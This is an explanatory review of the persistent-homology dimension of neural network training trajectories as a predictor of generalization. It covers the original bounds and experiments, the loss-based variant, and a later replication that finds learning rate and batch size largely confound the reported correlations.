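# Tests and criticisms of the fractal and topological generalization measures developed by Tolga Birdal and colleagues

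## How the PH dimension is computed and what it was said to predict

The persistent homology (PH) dimension measures how thoroughly a path fills the space around it. In machine learning, the path is the one a neural network's weights trace during training. In 2021 Tolga Birdal, Aaron Lou, Leonidas Guibas and Umut Şimşekli proposed that this dimension predicts how well a trained network will perform on data it has never seen, with a lower dimension indicating better performance. Several related measures followed, along with tests of whether any of them works.

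The PH dimension was said to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Most of the experiments described here measure the gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels 100% of its training images and 72% of its test images has a gap of 28 percentage points.

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a few training examples at random and changes the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on those examples. The number of examples per step is the batch size, and the factor that scales each change is the learning rate. The weights after each step are a point in a space with one coordinate per weight, and the sequence of these points is the training trajectory. The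 measures discussed here use only its late part, a few hundred or a few thousand steps near convergence, when the loss has nearly stopped falling but the weights still jitter because every batch is different.

The reason to look at the trajectory is that the classical approach, counting parameters, fails badly for neural networks. It estimates the gap as about √(d/N) for d weights and N training examples. With 20 million weights and 50,000 images, the estimate is 20, but the gap cannot exceed 1. Counting parameters also ranks networks in the wrong order. In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights. The 4-layer network had by far the fewest weights but a clearly larger gap than the others.

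They suggested that the trajectory is a fractal, a set so jagged that its dimension need not be a whole number, and that this dimension should replace the parameter count. A path through a space of 20 million coordinates can have a dimension below 2. They proved a bound on the gap in terms of this dimension, but only under the strong assumptions that SGD behaves like a particular kind of random process with occasional large jumps and that the fractal is regular in a technical sense. The 2021 work was meant to remove those assumptions and compute the dimension directly from stored weights.

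### From a cloud of weights to a dimension

The computation starts from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight edges that joins a finite set of points. The lifetime sum, E_α, is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power α. With α = 1, it is the length of the tree. The name "lifetime sum" comes from persistent homology, a technique that grows a ball around every point and records the scales at which separate clusters merge. These scales correspond to the edge lengths of the tree.

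Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, define the PH dimension of a trajectory as the smallest α at which E_α stays below some fixed limit, no matter which finite set of points one picks from the trajectory. Kozma, Lotker and Stupp, in *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension*, had already proved that this equals the upper box dimension, which measures how fast the number of non-overlapping small balls that fit in a set grows as the balls shrink.

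Nobody can check every finite set of points, and Adams, Aminian and colleagues (2018), in *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology*, knew of no method for computing a dimension defined that way. They estimated a close relative from random samples instead, and the 2021 algorithm works similarly:

1. Draw n of the stored weight vectors at random.
2. Build their minimum spanning tree and record its length, E_1.
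3. Increase n by a fixed step and repeat until the stored vectors run out.
4. Plot log E_1 against log n and fit a straight line. Call its slope m.
5. Return α/(1 − m), which for α = 1 is 1/(1 − m).

Points spread over a square show why this works. With 100 points on a square of side 1, neighbours are about 0.1 apart, so a tree with 99 edges has a length of about 10. With 400 points, the spacing halves to 0.05, and 399 edges give a length of about 20. Quadrupling the number of points doubles the length, so m = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and the algorithm returns 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. On a line segment, the tree runs from one end to the other, so its length stays the same however many points it joins. This gives m = 0 and a dimension of 1. A jagged curve for which four times as many points lengthen the tree by a factor of 1.59 has m = 1/3 and a dimension of 1.5.

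There is a gap in the argument for step 5. Birdal and colleagues justify it with an inequality: if the trajectory has dimension d, then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a constant D such that

E_α ≤ D · n^(1 − α/(d + ε))

for every set of n points on it. On the logarithmic plot the right-hand side is a straight line of slope 1 − α/(d + ε). The lifetime sum can never cross that line, so its own long-run slope m cannot be steeper. Rearranging m ≤ 1 − α/(d + ε) gives d + ε ≥ α/(1 − m). The inequality thus makes the estimate a lower bound on the dimension, although the paper presents it as an upper bound. If the sampled points all happened to lie along one edge of the square, the algorithm would return 1 for a set of dimension 2.

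To get the dimension itself, one must assume that the tree grows as fast as the inequality allows. Schweinhart (2018), in *Fractal Dimension and the Persistent Homology of Random Geometric Complexes*, proved that it does for independent random samples, provided that the share of sample points within a short distance r of any point scales as r^d. Some such condition is necessary. Schweinhart reports computations suggesting that, for certain chaotic systems, each choice of α gives a different dimension. Treating the algorithm's output as the true dimension therefore in effect requires the regularity assumption that the 2021 paper removed from the theory.

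### The 2021 bound

The link to generalization is a theorem with three main assumptions. The loss on any example never exceeds a constant B. The loss is also Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes it by at most L·r. Finally, the trajectory depends only weakly on the training data: the probability that a given pattern of training errors and a given shape of trajectory occur together is at most M times the product of their separate probabilities. Then, for a large enough number N of training examples, with probability at least 1 − γ,

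largest gap on the trajectory ≤ 2B · √( [(dim + 1) · log²(N·L²) + log(7M/γ)] / N ),

where dim is the PH dimension and the gap is a difference in average loss. Şimşekli and colleagues, who had used the same weak-dependence condition, conceded that it is hard to verify in practice.

This is an upper bound on the worst gap anywhere along the trajectory, and it does not imply that dimension and gap rise together. With N = 50,000, B = L = M = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.17 for a dimension of 2 and about 0.19 for a dimension of 3. A network of dimension 2 with a gap of 0.15 and a network of dimension 3 with a gap of 0.02 would both satisfy it. In real networks L and M are unknown and may change between training runs, which further weakens the link between dimension and gap. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the PH dimension ranks networks correctly by their gaps.

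### The 2021 experiments

Birdal and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet, fully connected networks of 5 and 7 layers, and a 9-layer convolutional network. The data were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, trained to convergence, and estimated the dimension from 1,000 late iterates for AlexNet and 200 for the other networks. In their plots, a lower dimension goes with higher test accuracy. For AlexNet, it also goes with a smaller generalization gap under three optimizers (SGD, RMSprop and Adam).

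They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks, for every pair of trained models, whether the model with the higher dimension also has the larger gap. The coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. For AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, τ was 0.933 at batch size 64, 0.357 at batch size 100 and 0.733 at batch size 128. The dimension therefore ranked about 97%, 68% and 87% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop at batch size 100 has no obvious explanation. They also report a p-value of 0.0157, averaged over batch sizes, but an average of p-values has no standard interpretation.

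These rankings depend on small differences. The plotted dimensions for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 range from roughly 2.3 to 2.6, which corresponds to fitted slopes between about 0.57 and 0.62.

Birdal and colleagues checked the algorithm on artificial random paths in 128 dimensions whose true fractal dimension, between 1 and 2, is known from theory. The estimates were close to the true values, though slightly too high, and improved as the number of points rose from 100 to 1,500. They were also more accurate than those from TwoNN, a popular alternative. With few points, however, all the estimators gave values that were too high, and 200 iterates per network is near the bottom of the tested range. The artificial paths were also of the type with jumps that the 2020 theory uses to model SGD, so the check supports the algorithm more than it supports the theory.

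The jumps suggest why a low dimension might accompany a small gap. A path of small steps separated by large jumps leaves its points in tight clusters, and such paths have a low dimension. For a 7-layer network on CIFAR-10, Birdal and colleagues found stronger clustering among the last 200 weight vectors where the PH dimension was lower. They attribute this to large jumps in SGD but note that they have no rigorous proof.

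Birdal and colleagues also tried to lower the dimension during training. The whole computation is differentiable, so they added the estimated dimension of a sliding window of recent iterates to the training loss as a penalty. They tested this on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 at five learning rates with ten trials. The penalty lowered the estimated dimension every time and raised test accuracy, with p < 0.05 at every learning rate except 0.01. That exception weakens the case that the lower dimension caused the gains, because the dimension fell the most at 0.01, from 4.2 to 3.75, and only from 3.21 to 3.13 at 0.001. The gains were largest where the network had trained poorly without the penalty, so part of the benefit may come from better optimization rather than from the lower dimension itself.

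### Measuring distance by the loss

The Lipschitz assumption was the weakest part of the theory. For a fully connected network, L can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, a paper without Birdal, removed the assumption by changing the distance. Instead of the ordinary Euclidean distance between two weight vectors w and w′, they use the average difference between their losses on the training examples z_1, …, z_N:

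ρ(w, w′) = (1/N) · Σ |ℓ(w, z_i) − ℓ(w′, z_i)|.

The earlier proofs cover the trajectory with small balls, bound the gap at the centre of each ball, and then show that every other point in a ball behaves much like its centre. With Euclidean distance, that last step needs the Lipschitz condition, which ensures that nearby weight vectors have similar losses. With ρ, two weight vectors are close only if their training losses are close, so the step holds by definition for the training loss. Because ρ contains no information about loss on new data, Dupuis and colleagues sort the trajectory into bands of similar expected loss on new data. This complicates the mutual information term, which measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the training data. They obtained a simpler term under an extra stability assumption, but the resulting bound shrinks more slowly as N grows. *Uniform Generalization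 Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) later restored the usual rate of N^(−1/2) under a different assumption.

The algorithm stays the same, except that ρ replaces Euclidean distance. Computing ρ requires evaluating the loss on the training examples at every stored iterate, although a random 40% of the examples gave almost identical dimensions on MNIST and a housing dataset.

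The experiments were more systematic than the 2021 ones. Dupuis and colleagues chose six learning rates and six batch sizes, trained a network for each of the 36 combinations, and then ran SGD for 5,000 more steps to collect the trajectory. They computed trees on 20 subsets of between 1,000 and 5,000 iterates. For MNIST and for California Housing, a house-price prediction task, they repeated the grid with ten random seeds.

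Correlations over such a grid can mislead, because a hyperparameter (a training setting such as the learning rate) may change both the measure and the gap, so that the two move together although neither affects the other. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* and introduced a partial remedy, the granulated Kendall coefficient Ψ. On the 6×6 grid, one fixes a batch size, computes τ over the six learning rates, and averages the result over all batch sizes. One then does the same with batch size and learning rate exchanged, and averages the two numbers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary measure that perfectly tracks a network's depth and is otherwise random. In their experiments, it would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

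The table gives the correlations that Dupuis and colleagues report between the gap and the Euclidean and loss-based versions of the dimension. It includes Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation (unrelated to the distance ρ). The gap is a difference in accuracy, except for the housing data, where it is a difference in loss.

| Network and data | Spearman's ρ, Euclidean | Spearman's ρ, loss-based | Kendall's τ, Euclidean | Kendall's τ, loss-based | Ψ, Euclidean | Ψ, loss-based |
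|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The loss-based version does better in every row, most clearly for the 7-layer housing network, where the Euclidean version nearly fails. (The loss-based τ of 0.77 in that row may be a copying error, because it and its standard deviation are identical to the Spearman figures.) But when Dupuis and colleagues measured the gap on MNIST by loss instead of accuracy, the Euclidean version did slightly better for the 5-layer network, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76 against 0.73. Both versions did worse at the highest learning rates and smallest batch sizes,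 possibly because noisier trajectories need more points for a good estimate.

High values of Ψ do not establish causation, because the learning rate still varies within each row of the grid. Any quantity that merely rises or falls with the learning rate will score well if the gap does the same. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) reran this grid to test how much of the correlation the learning rate could explain.

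## Whether learning rate and batch size explain the correlation

Five researchers outside Birdal's group did the rerun. Charlie Tan and Michael Bronstein worked in computer science at Oxford, and Inés García-Redondo, Qiquan Wang and Anthea Monod in mathematics at Imperial College London. They used the 2023 code and thanked Birdal for helpful discussions. In *Topological Invariants for Data*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Monod, García-Redondo (2025) wrote that the team had found "evidence that challenges the established theory".

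They kept the networks, the data and the 6×6 grid of learning rates and batch sizes from 2023 almost unchanged. They used ten seeds per combination for the fully connected networks, giving 360 networks for each case, and one seed for AlexNet, giving 36. Learning rates ran from 0.001 to 0.01 for the housing data and from 0.005 to 0.1 for the images. They trained with plain SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay or dropout. They counted a classifier as converged at 100% training accuracy, and a housing network once its training loss changed by less than 0.5% between checks 2,000 steps apart. As before, they used the next 5,000 steps as the trajectory.

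Every classifier had reached 100% training accuracy, so its generalization gap is essentially its test error. Ranking the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by gap is therefore the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

### The replication and two simple baselines

Tan and colleagues compared the PH dimension with two quantities that take much less computation. One is the norm of the final weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), a classical measure of complexity. The other is the learning rate divided by the batch size. They point out that this ratio is known before training starts, so it is not a measure of generalization. It shows how well one can rank the networks from their settings alone.

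The table gives Spearman's ρ between each quantity and the gap.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

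Nine of the ten dimension results are within 0.1 of those from 2023, so the original correlations were not specific to one set of training runs. The exception is the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, for which Dupuis and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.93. Tan and colleagues trace the reversal of this correlation to several networks with high learning rates and very high dimensions, but they could not explain why such networks appeared only in their runs.

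A few stray networks could not have caused so large a change, because Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the values. If the dimension ranked all 36 networks perfectly and the k networks with the lowest dimensions then moved to the top, the correlation would become 1 − 6k(36 − k)/1295. Six such networks would lower it to 0.17, and it would take about twelve, a third of the grid, to reach −0.31. The dimension estimate is also unstable here. When Tan and colleagues extended AlexNet training to 15,000 steps after convergence, the loss-based dimensions from the first and last 5,000 steps had a rank correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.92 for the Euclidean version.

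On the three classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the generalization gap better than either version of the dimension. The correlation is negative, so larger steps and smaller batches go with a smaller gap, as earlier work had found. The ratio also does well on the granulated Kendall coefficient Ψ, which was meant to limit the influence of hyperparameters. For the 7-layer MNIST network, its Ψ is −0.91, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for the two dimensions. A high Ψ is therefore not evidence that the dimension contains information beyond the training settings.

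On the housing data, by contrast, the ratio is nearly useless, while the loss-based dimension reaches 0.78 and 0.67. The dimension must therefore reflect something other than this ratio, although the weight norm does even better.

The norm has a serious weakness of its own, because its correlation is positive on housing and negative on classification. Anyone using it on a new task would first need to find out which sign applies. The Euclidean dimension's correlation has the predicted sign in all five cases. Tan and colleagues nevertheless presented the norm as a main finding in an early abstract, writing that it "correlates more strongly with the generalization gap". In the published abstract, they dropped this claim and referred instead to "confounding effects", but they kept the numbers in the paper.

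### Holding the learning rate fixed

If the learning rate drives both the dimension and the gap, it is a confounder, and partial correlation is a way to remove its effect. One predicts the dimension from the learning rate, predicts the gap from the learning rate, and correlates the errors of the two predictions. For straight-line predictions, this gives

partial correlation = (r_DG − r_DL · r_GL) / √[(1 − r_DL²)(1 − r_GL²)],

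where r_DG is the ordinary correlation between dimension and gap, and r_DL and r_GL are their correlations with the learning rate. Suppose that r_DL and r_GL are both −0.9. An ordinary correlation of 0.81 is then exactly what the learning rate would produce by itself, and the partial correlation is 0. An ordinary correlation of 0.90 leaves a partial correlation of 0.47.

Tan and colleagues computed partial correlations separately for each batch size, using 60 networks per batch size (six learning rates with ten seeds each). With 60 networks, a partial correlation is statistically significant if it is above about 0.26 or below about −0.26. The table gives the Spearman partial correlations. Where a column heading has two batch sizes, the first is for housing and the second is for MNIST.

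| Network, data and version | 32 | 65 / 76 | 99 / 121 | 132 / 166 | 166 / 211 | 200 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST, Euclidean | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 5 layers, MNIST, loss-based | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 layers, MNIST, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 7 layers, MNIST, loss-based | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
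| 5 layers, housing, Euclidean | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 5 layers, housing, loss-based | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.65 |
| 7 layers, housing, Euclidean | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 7 layers, housing, loss-based | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.73 | −0.18 | −0.70 | −0.82 |

For the 5-layer MNIST network, the Euclidean value drops from 0.63 at batch size 32 to −0.08 at 76 and stays near zero, so the learning rate could account for nearly all of the original correlation at those larger batch sizes. The loss-based values are significant more often, in 17 of 24 cases compared with 8 to 10 of 24 for the Euclidean values. The Euclidean count is a range because one p-value is borderline and another looks like a misprint. For the 7-layer MNIST network, the loss-based value is significant at every batch size, although it declines steadily from 0.82 to 0.30.

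The large negative values on housing are harder to interpret because their signs may be wrong. As reported, −0.82 means that among 7-layer networks with the same batch size and learning rate, a higher dimension is strongly associated with a smaller gap, the reverse of the prediction. But in an earlier version of the paper, the ordinary correlations on housing had almost the same sizes as in the final version and the opposite sign. For this network, the earlier version has −0.67 and the final version has 0.67. Tan and colleagues had probably subtracted the two losses in the other order. If the partial correlations still follow the old convention, most of the strong housing results support the loss-based dimension, although the results at batch size 32 would contradict the prediction for the 7-layer network.

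In the earlier version, the weight norm's partial correlation with the gap for the 5-layer MNIST network was 0.78 at batch size 32 and close to zero at batch sizes of 166 and above, although its ordinary correlation was about −0.9. So on MNIST the learning rate explains the norm's correlation with the gap at least as well as it explains the dimension's. On housing, the norm's partial correlations were between −0.71 and −0.93, with the same sign as its ordinary correlations in that version, so there the norm does carry information beyond the learning rate.

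### Testing for independence

Partial correlation removes only the part of the learning rate's influence that the regression captures. If the dimension and the gap follow similar curves as the learning rate rises, a straight-line fit leaves part of the curve in both sets of errors, so the errors will correlate. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran a test that compares only networks with the same learning rate.

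The test uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the dimension reduces uncertainty about the gap once the learning rate is known:

I(D; G | L) = Σ p(d, g, l) · log [ p(d, g | l) / (p(d | l) · p(g | l)) ].

Here D is the dimension, G the gap and L the learning rate, and the sum runs over all their values. The sum is zero exactly when dimension and gap are independent at every learning rate. Even then, an estimate from a finite number of networks will be above zero, so the test needs a baseline. For each batch size, the test splits the 60 networks into six groups of ten by learning rate, then repeatedly shuffles the values within each group and recomputes the estimate. Shuffling removes any link between dimension and gap within each group but preserves the effect of the learning rate. If the real estimate is extreme compared with the shuffled ones, the test rejects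 independence.

The tests rejected independence at the 0.05 level in 4 of 24 cases on MNIST and 20 of 24 on housing. Tan and colleagues conclude that dimension and gap "can be considered to be conditionally independent" for most batch sizes on MNIST, and that the two are dependent in the housing tests.

The MNIST conclusion is too strong. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a dependence, and ten networks per group are very few for estimating a joint distribution. If dimension and gap were independent, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but for the loss-based version on the 5-layer network they are 0.23, 0.28, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.01. Combining these six with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values from separate tests, gives about 0.004. The same calculation for the 7-layer network gives about 0.02. These figures are approximate because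 networks with different batch sizes share the same ten seeds, but they are evidence against independence for the loss-based version. For the Euclidean version on the 5-layer network, the combined value is about 0.18, which is only weak evidence of dependence.

The housing result is less favourable to the dimension than it looks. For the 7-layer network, the Euclidean version has partial correlations of only 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 at the three largest batch sizes, yet the test rejects independence at all three with p-values that round to 0.00. Mutual information has no sign, so the test also detects relationships that change direction from one learning rate to another, and such relationships are of no use for ranking networks.

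### Confounder or intermediate step

Tan and colleagues treat the learning rate as a possible confounder, but the same correlations could arise if the dimension were an intermediate step in the causal chain. The learning rate determines how SGD moves, so it might change the shape of the trajectory, which might then affect the generalization gap. In that case, controlling for the learning rate would also remove most of the effect under study, much as comparing only patients on the same dose of a drug would hide most of the benefit it provides by lowering blood pressure.

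The learning rate can affect the Euclidean dimension only by changing the trajectory's shape, not merely by making every step longer. If all distances on the trajectory double, every spanning tree doubles in length, so the logarithmic plot moves up by log 2 and its slope stays the same.

When the learning rate and batch size are fixed, training runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If a lower dimension causes a smaller generalization gap, seeds that produce a lower dimension should also tend to produce a smaller gap. This pattern would support the causal account but not prove it, because the seed could affect both quantities separately. Its absence would be weak evidence against the account, since different seeds may give nearly the same dimension and the estimates are noisy.

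Tan and colleagues estimated the dimension for the 5-layer MNIST network from three successive stretches of 5,000 steps, and comparing these estimates shows how noisy they are. Euclidean estimates from different stretches typically differed by less than 1%, but that was enough to change the order of the networks. Across both versions of the dimension, the rank correlations between stretches were 0.45 to 0.65. If two estimates of the same quantity have a correlation of about 0.5, noise multiplies the correlation of either one with anything else by about √0.5, or 0.7. A true partial correlation of 0.35 would then appear as 0.25, just short of significance with 60 networks.

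The baseline correlations also help test whether training settings affect the gap only through dimension. If they did, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between settings and gap would equal the correlation between settings and dimension times the correlation between dimension and gap, so it could not be stronger than either. For the 7-layer MNIST network, the ratio of learning rate to batch size correlates with the gap at −0.98, and the loss-based dimension only at 0.88. The settings therefore cannot affect the gap only through the measured dimension. Either they also act in other ways, or the estimate is a noisy reading of a true dimension that would predict the gap better. This argument does not apply to housing, where the ratio correlates weakly with the gap.

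A more direct test is to change the dimension while keeping the learning rate fixed, as Birdal and colleagues did with their 2021 penalty. That result does not settle the question either, because the penalty may also have improved optimization.

### What the grid can and cannot decide

A measure can be useful for prediction without being causal. But the PH dimension requires thousands of stored weight vectors, so it should at least predict generalization better than the ratio of learning rate to batch size, both of which are already known. On classification tasks, it does not. On the housing data it does, but the norm of a single weight vector predicts better still.

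These comparisons cover only a grid of learning rates and batch sizes that Tan and colleagues describe as narrow in range and unconventional. They suspect that Dupuis and colleagues chose these values so that every network would converge, and that this may have contributed to the significant correlations reported in 2023. A wider grid could strengthen or weaken the results, and Tan's colleague García-Redondo still listed one as future work in a June 2025 talk. Birdal's own group later found weak correlations when only the batch size varied. The comparisons also use only plain SGD, so they leave out common practices such as lowering the learning rate during training or using batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network.

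Tan and colleagues also found no pattern that would explain in theory why the dimension fails where it does. The steady decline with batch size on MNIST might help explain it, but nothing similar appears on the housing data. The decline could arise because small batches make SGD noisier and so produce larger differences between seeds, which would make a real relationship easier to detect. Nonlinear effects of the learning rate could also produce it, and the independence tests, with ten networks per group, are too weak to rule out either explanation.

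The ratio of learning rate to batch size cannot distinguish between networks trained with the same settings, even if they generalize differently. A measure computed from the trajectory could in principle do so. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping the learning rate and batch size constant and changing the initial weights or the width of the network.

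## Adversarial initialization, network width and what the bounds allow

Networks trained from random initial weights tend to generalize about equally well with the same data and settings. To produce networks that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data, Tan and colleagues used adversarial initialization, which Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas introduced in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019).

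### Starting from memorized labels

The method works in three steps:

1. Copy each training image several times, blank out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and give every copy a random label.
2. Train a network with plain SGD until it reproduces all these labels. The labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorize them.
3. Switch to the original images with their true labels, and continue training from the memorizing weights.

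Liu and colleagues tried this with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Networks from both kinds of starting point reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and only 56.0% from memorizing weights, so the generalization gap grew from 15 to 44 percentage points. In step 3, the network moved a distance of only 0.21 relative to the size of its final weights, compared with 0.95 in normal training from a random start. It apparently changed just enough to fit the true labels and kept most of the effects of memorization.

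The damage from adversarial initialization depends on using plain SGD. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, test accuracy was about 89% from either initialization. With momentum, data augmentation and weight decay together, it was 95.3% from either initialization. Tan and colleagues left these techniques out to stay close to the theory's assumptions. Their test is therefore fair to the theory, but standard training would mostly repair the failure it examines.

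They used a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128 for every network. The main text of their paper lists 30 random seeds for the housing data and MNIST and 20 for AlexNet, but the appendix lists 30 for MNIST and AlexNet and 20 for a small convolutional network (CNN) on CIFAR-10. The appendix is probably right, because the paper discusses results for those three networks and none for housing.

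For the 5-layer MNIST network and the CNN, the adversarially initialized networks had larger generalization gaps but lower Euclidean and loss-based PH dimensions, the reverse of the prediction. For AlexNet, both versions correctly gave the adversarially initialized networks higher dimensions. The paper plots these results without a table of values and does not explain why the networks differ. The loss-based version had failed for AlexNet on the grid of learning rates and batch sizes, so success on one test does not guarantee success on another, even for the same network and data.

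The learning rate and batch size never changed, so they cannot explain these failures. Memorization, however, could affect the dimension in a way that has little to do with generalization. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) points out that once a network fits every training example exactly, both the gradient and its variation between batches vanish, so SGD stops moving. The classification loss that Tan and colleagues used never quite reaches zero, so their networks kept moving. But if the random part of the motion shrinks faster than the steady drift, the path approaches a smooth curve, which has dimension 1 however badly the network generalizes. The adversarially initialized networks would then have lower dimensions if they fitted the training data more closely when recording began. This is a conjecture, but Tan and colleagues' requirement of 100% training accuracy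 does not rule it out, since two networks can both reach 100% with quite different losses.

The norm of the weights might not predict generalization any better here. On the image tasks in the grid, a larger norm went with a smaller generalization gap, but Liu and colleagues found that adversarial initialization of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 led to larger norms and worse generalization.

### Changing the width

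Tan and colleagues also trained the CNN at many widths on CIFAR-100, with three seeds per width. Its four convolutional layers have c, 2c, 4c and 8c channels, and they varied c. This setup can produce double descent, in which test error falls as the network gets wider, rises around the width at which the network can barely fit all the training data, and then falls again. A common explanation is that a network just large enough to fit the data can do so only with an irregular function, whereas a wider one can fit the same data in many ways, some of them much smoother.

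Test accuracy and the Euclidean dimension both showed this pattern. The generalization gap changed in only one direction up to c = 16, so the Euclidean dimension did not track it. The loss-based dimension tracked neither the gap nor test accuracy, and it varied widely between seeds near the dip in accuracy.

On the earlier grid, every classifier had reached 100% training accuracy, so test accuracy and gap gave the same ranking. Here the narrow networks could not fit the training data, so test accuracy no longer determined the gap. A narrow network with 40% training accuracy and 30% test accuracy would have a gap of 10 points, while a wider one with 90% and 28% would have a gap of 62 points, although their test accuracies are almost equal.

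In the 2021 experiments, a lower Euclidean dimension went with higher test accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe the dimension as "correlating with test accuracy", which gets the sign wrong if they mean a positive correlation.

The width test is weaker evidence against the dimension than the adversarial initialization test. Tan and colleagues stopped every run after 250,000 steps because some networks never reached 100% training accuracy, so the narrow networks may not have been near convergence when their trajectories were recorded. Still, the dimension was meant to replace the parameter count as a measure of complexity, so it should work for networks of different sizes.

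### Whether the failures refute the theory

These results don't contradict the theorems, which give upper bounds on the generalization gap. Only a gap larger than the whole bound would refute them, and the bound contains quantities that nobody knows how to compute for ordinary networks. Tan and colleagues conjecture that the experiments may violate the theorems' assumptions, or that the mutual information term may be so large that the dimension barely affects the bound.

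The experiments do not meet the theorems' requirement that the loss be bounded and change continuously with the weights. The training loss is unbounded, and classification error is bounded but jumps between 0 and 1 as the weights change, so the theorems do not strictly cover the accuracy gaps in these experiments. The Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, could also differ between normal and adversarially initialized networks. A difference in L cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss-based bound does not contain L and the loss-based dimension failed on the same two networks.

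As for the mutual information term, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, a student project that Şimşekli and Dupuis supervised, define the total mutual information between a training set S and a trajectory W as

I∞(S, W) = log sup_A [ P(A) / P₀(A) ].

Here A is any event involving both S and W, P(A) is its actual probability, and P₀(A) is the probability it would have if S and W were independent. If the trajectory does not depend on the data, the ratio is always 1 and the term is zero. If there are k equally likely training sets and the one used can be identified from the trajectory, the term is log k. The term can be infinite for continuous data. Leroux and colleagues report that researchers can control the term for certain idealized continuous-time processes, but that no usable bound is known for the optimizers people use in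 practice.

In the 2021 bound, the trajectory's dependence on the data appears as log M, where M limits a similar ratio. With N = 50,000 training images and L = 1, raising the dimension by 1 adds log²(50,000), or about 117, under the square root, the same as raising log M by 117. The dimensions of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 differed by about 0.3 across training runs, which is equivalent to a change of about 35 in log M, or about 50 bits. That is about a thousandth of a bit per training image. If two networks differ by more than that in how strongly their trajectories depend on the data, the bound can rank them in the opposite order from their dimensions.

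With B = 1, the bound becomes useless once log M reaches 12,500, or about 0.36 bits per image, because it then exceeds 1 whatever the dimension. Networks can store that much, since they can memorize random labels in ten classes, which takes about 3.3 bits per image.

Adversarial initialization may increase this dependence, although Tan and colleagues did not measure this. Unlike the usual random starting weights, the adversarial ones contain information about the training set, because the network first memorized random labels for the same images that Tan and colleagues later used for real training. To reproduce those labels, the network must tell individual images apart, so its weights may reveal which images it saw. Later training could erase this information, but the short distance that Liu and colleagues measured suggests that much of it survives.

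This could explain how a low dimension and a large gap are both consistent with the bound, but it does not explain why AlexNet was ranked correctly after the same kind of pre-training. One could test the idea by memorizing random labels on a separate set of images, which would make the starting weights independent of the training set. If the resulting networks still had large gaps and low dimensions, information in the starting weights could not be the reason.

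The bound may therefore be correct while the dimension fails as a predictor, because the other terms can differ between networks.

### Replacing mutual information with stability

Birdal's group has acknowledged this problem. In *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, including Birdal and Şimşekli, write that earlier experiments discarded the mutual information term, which left the reason for their success "unclear". The paper, first released in July 2025 and revised in January 2026, replaces the term with a property called random set stability.

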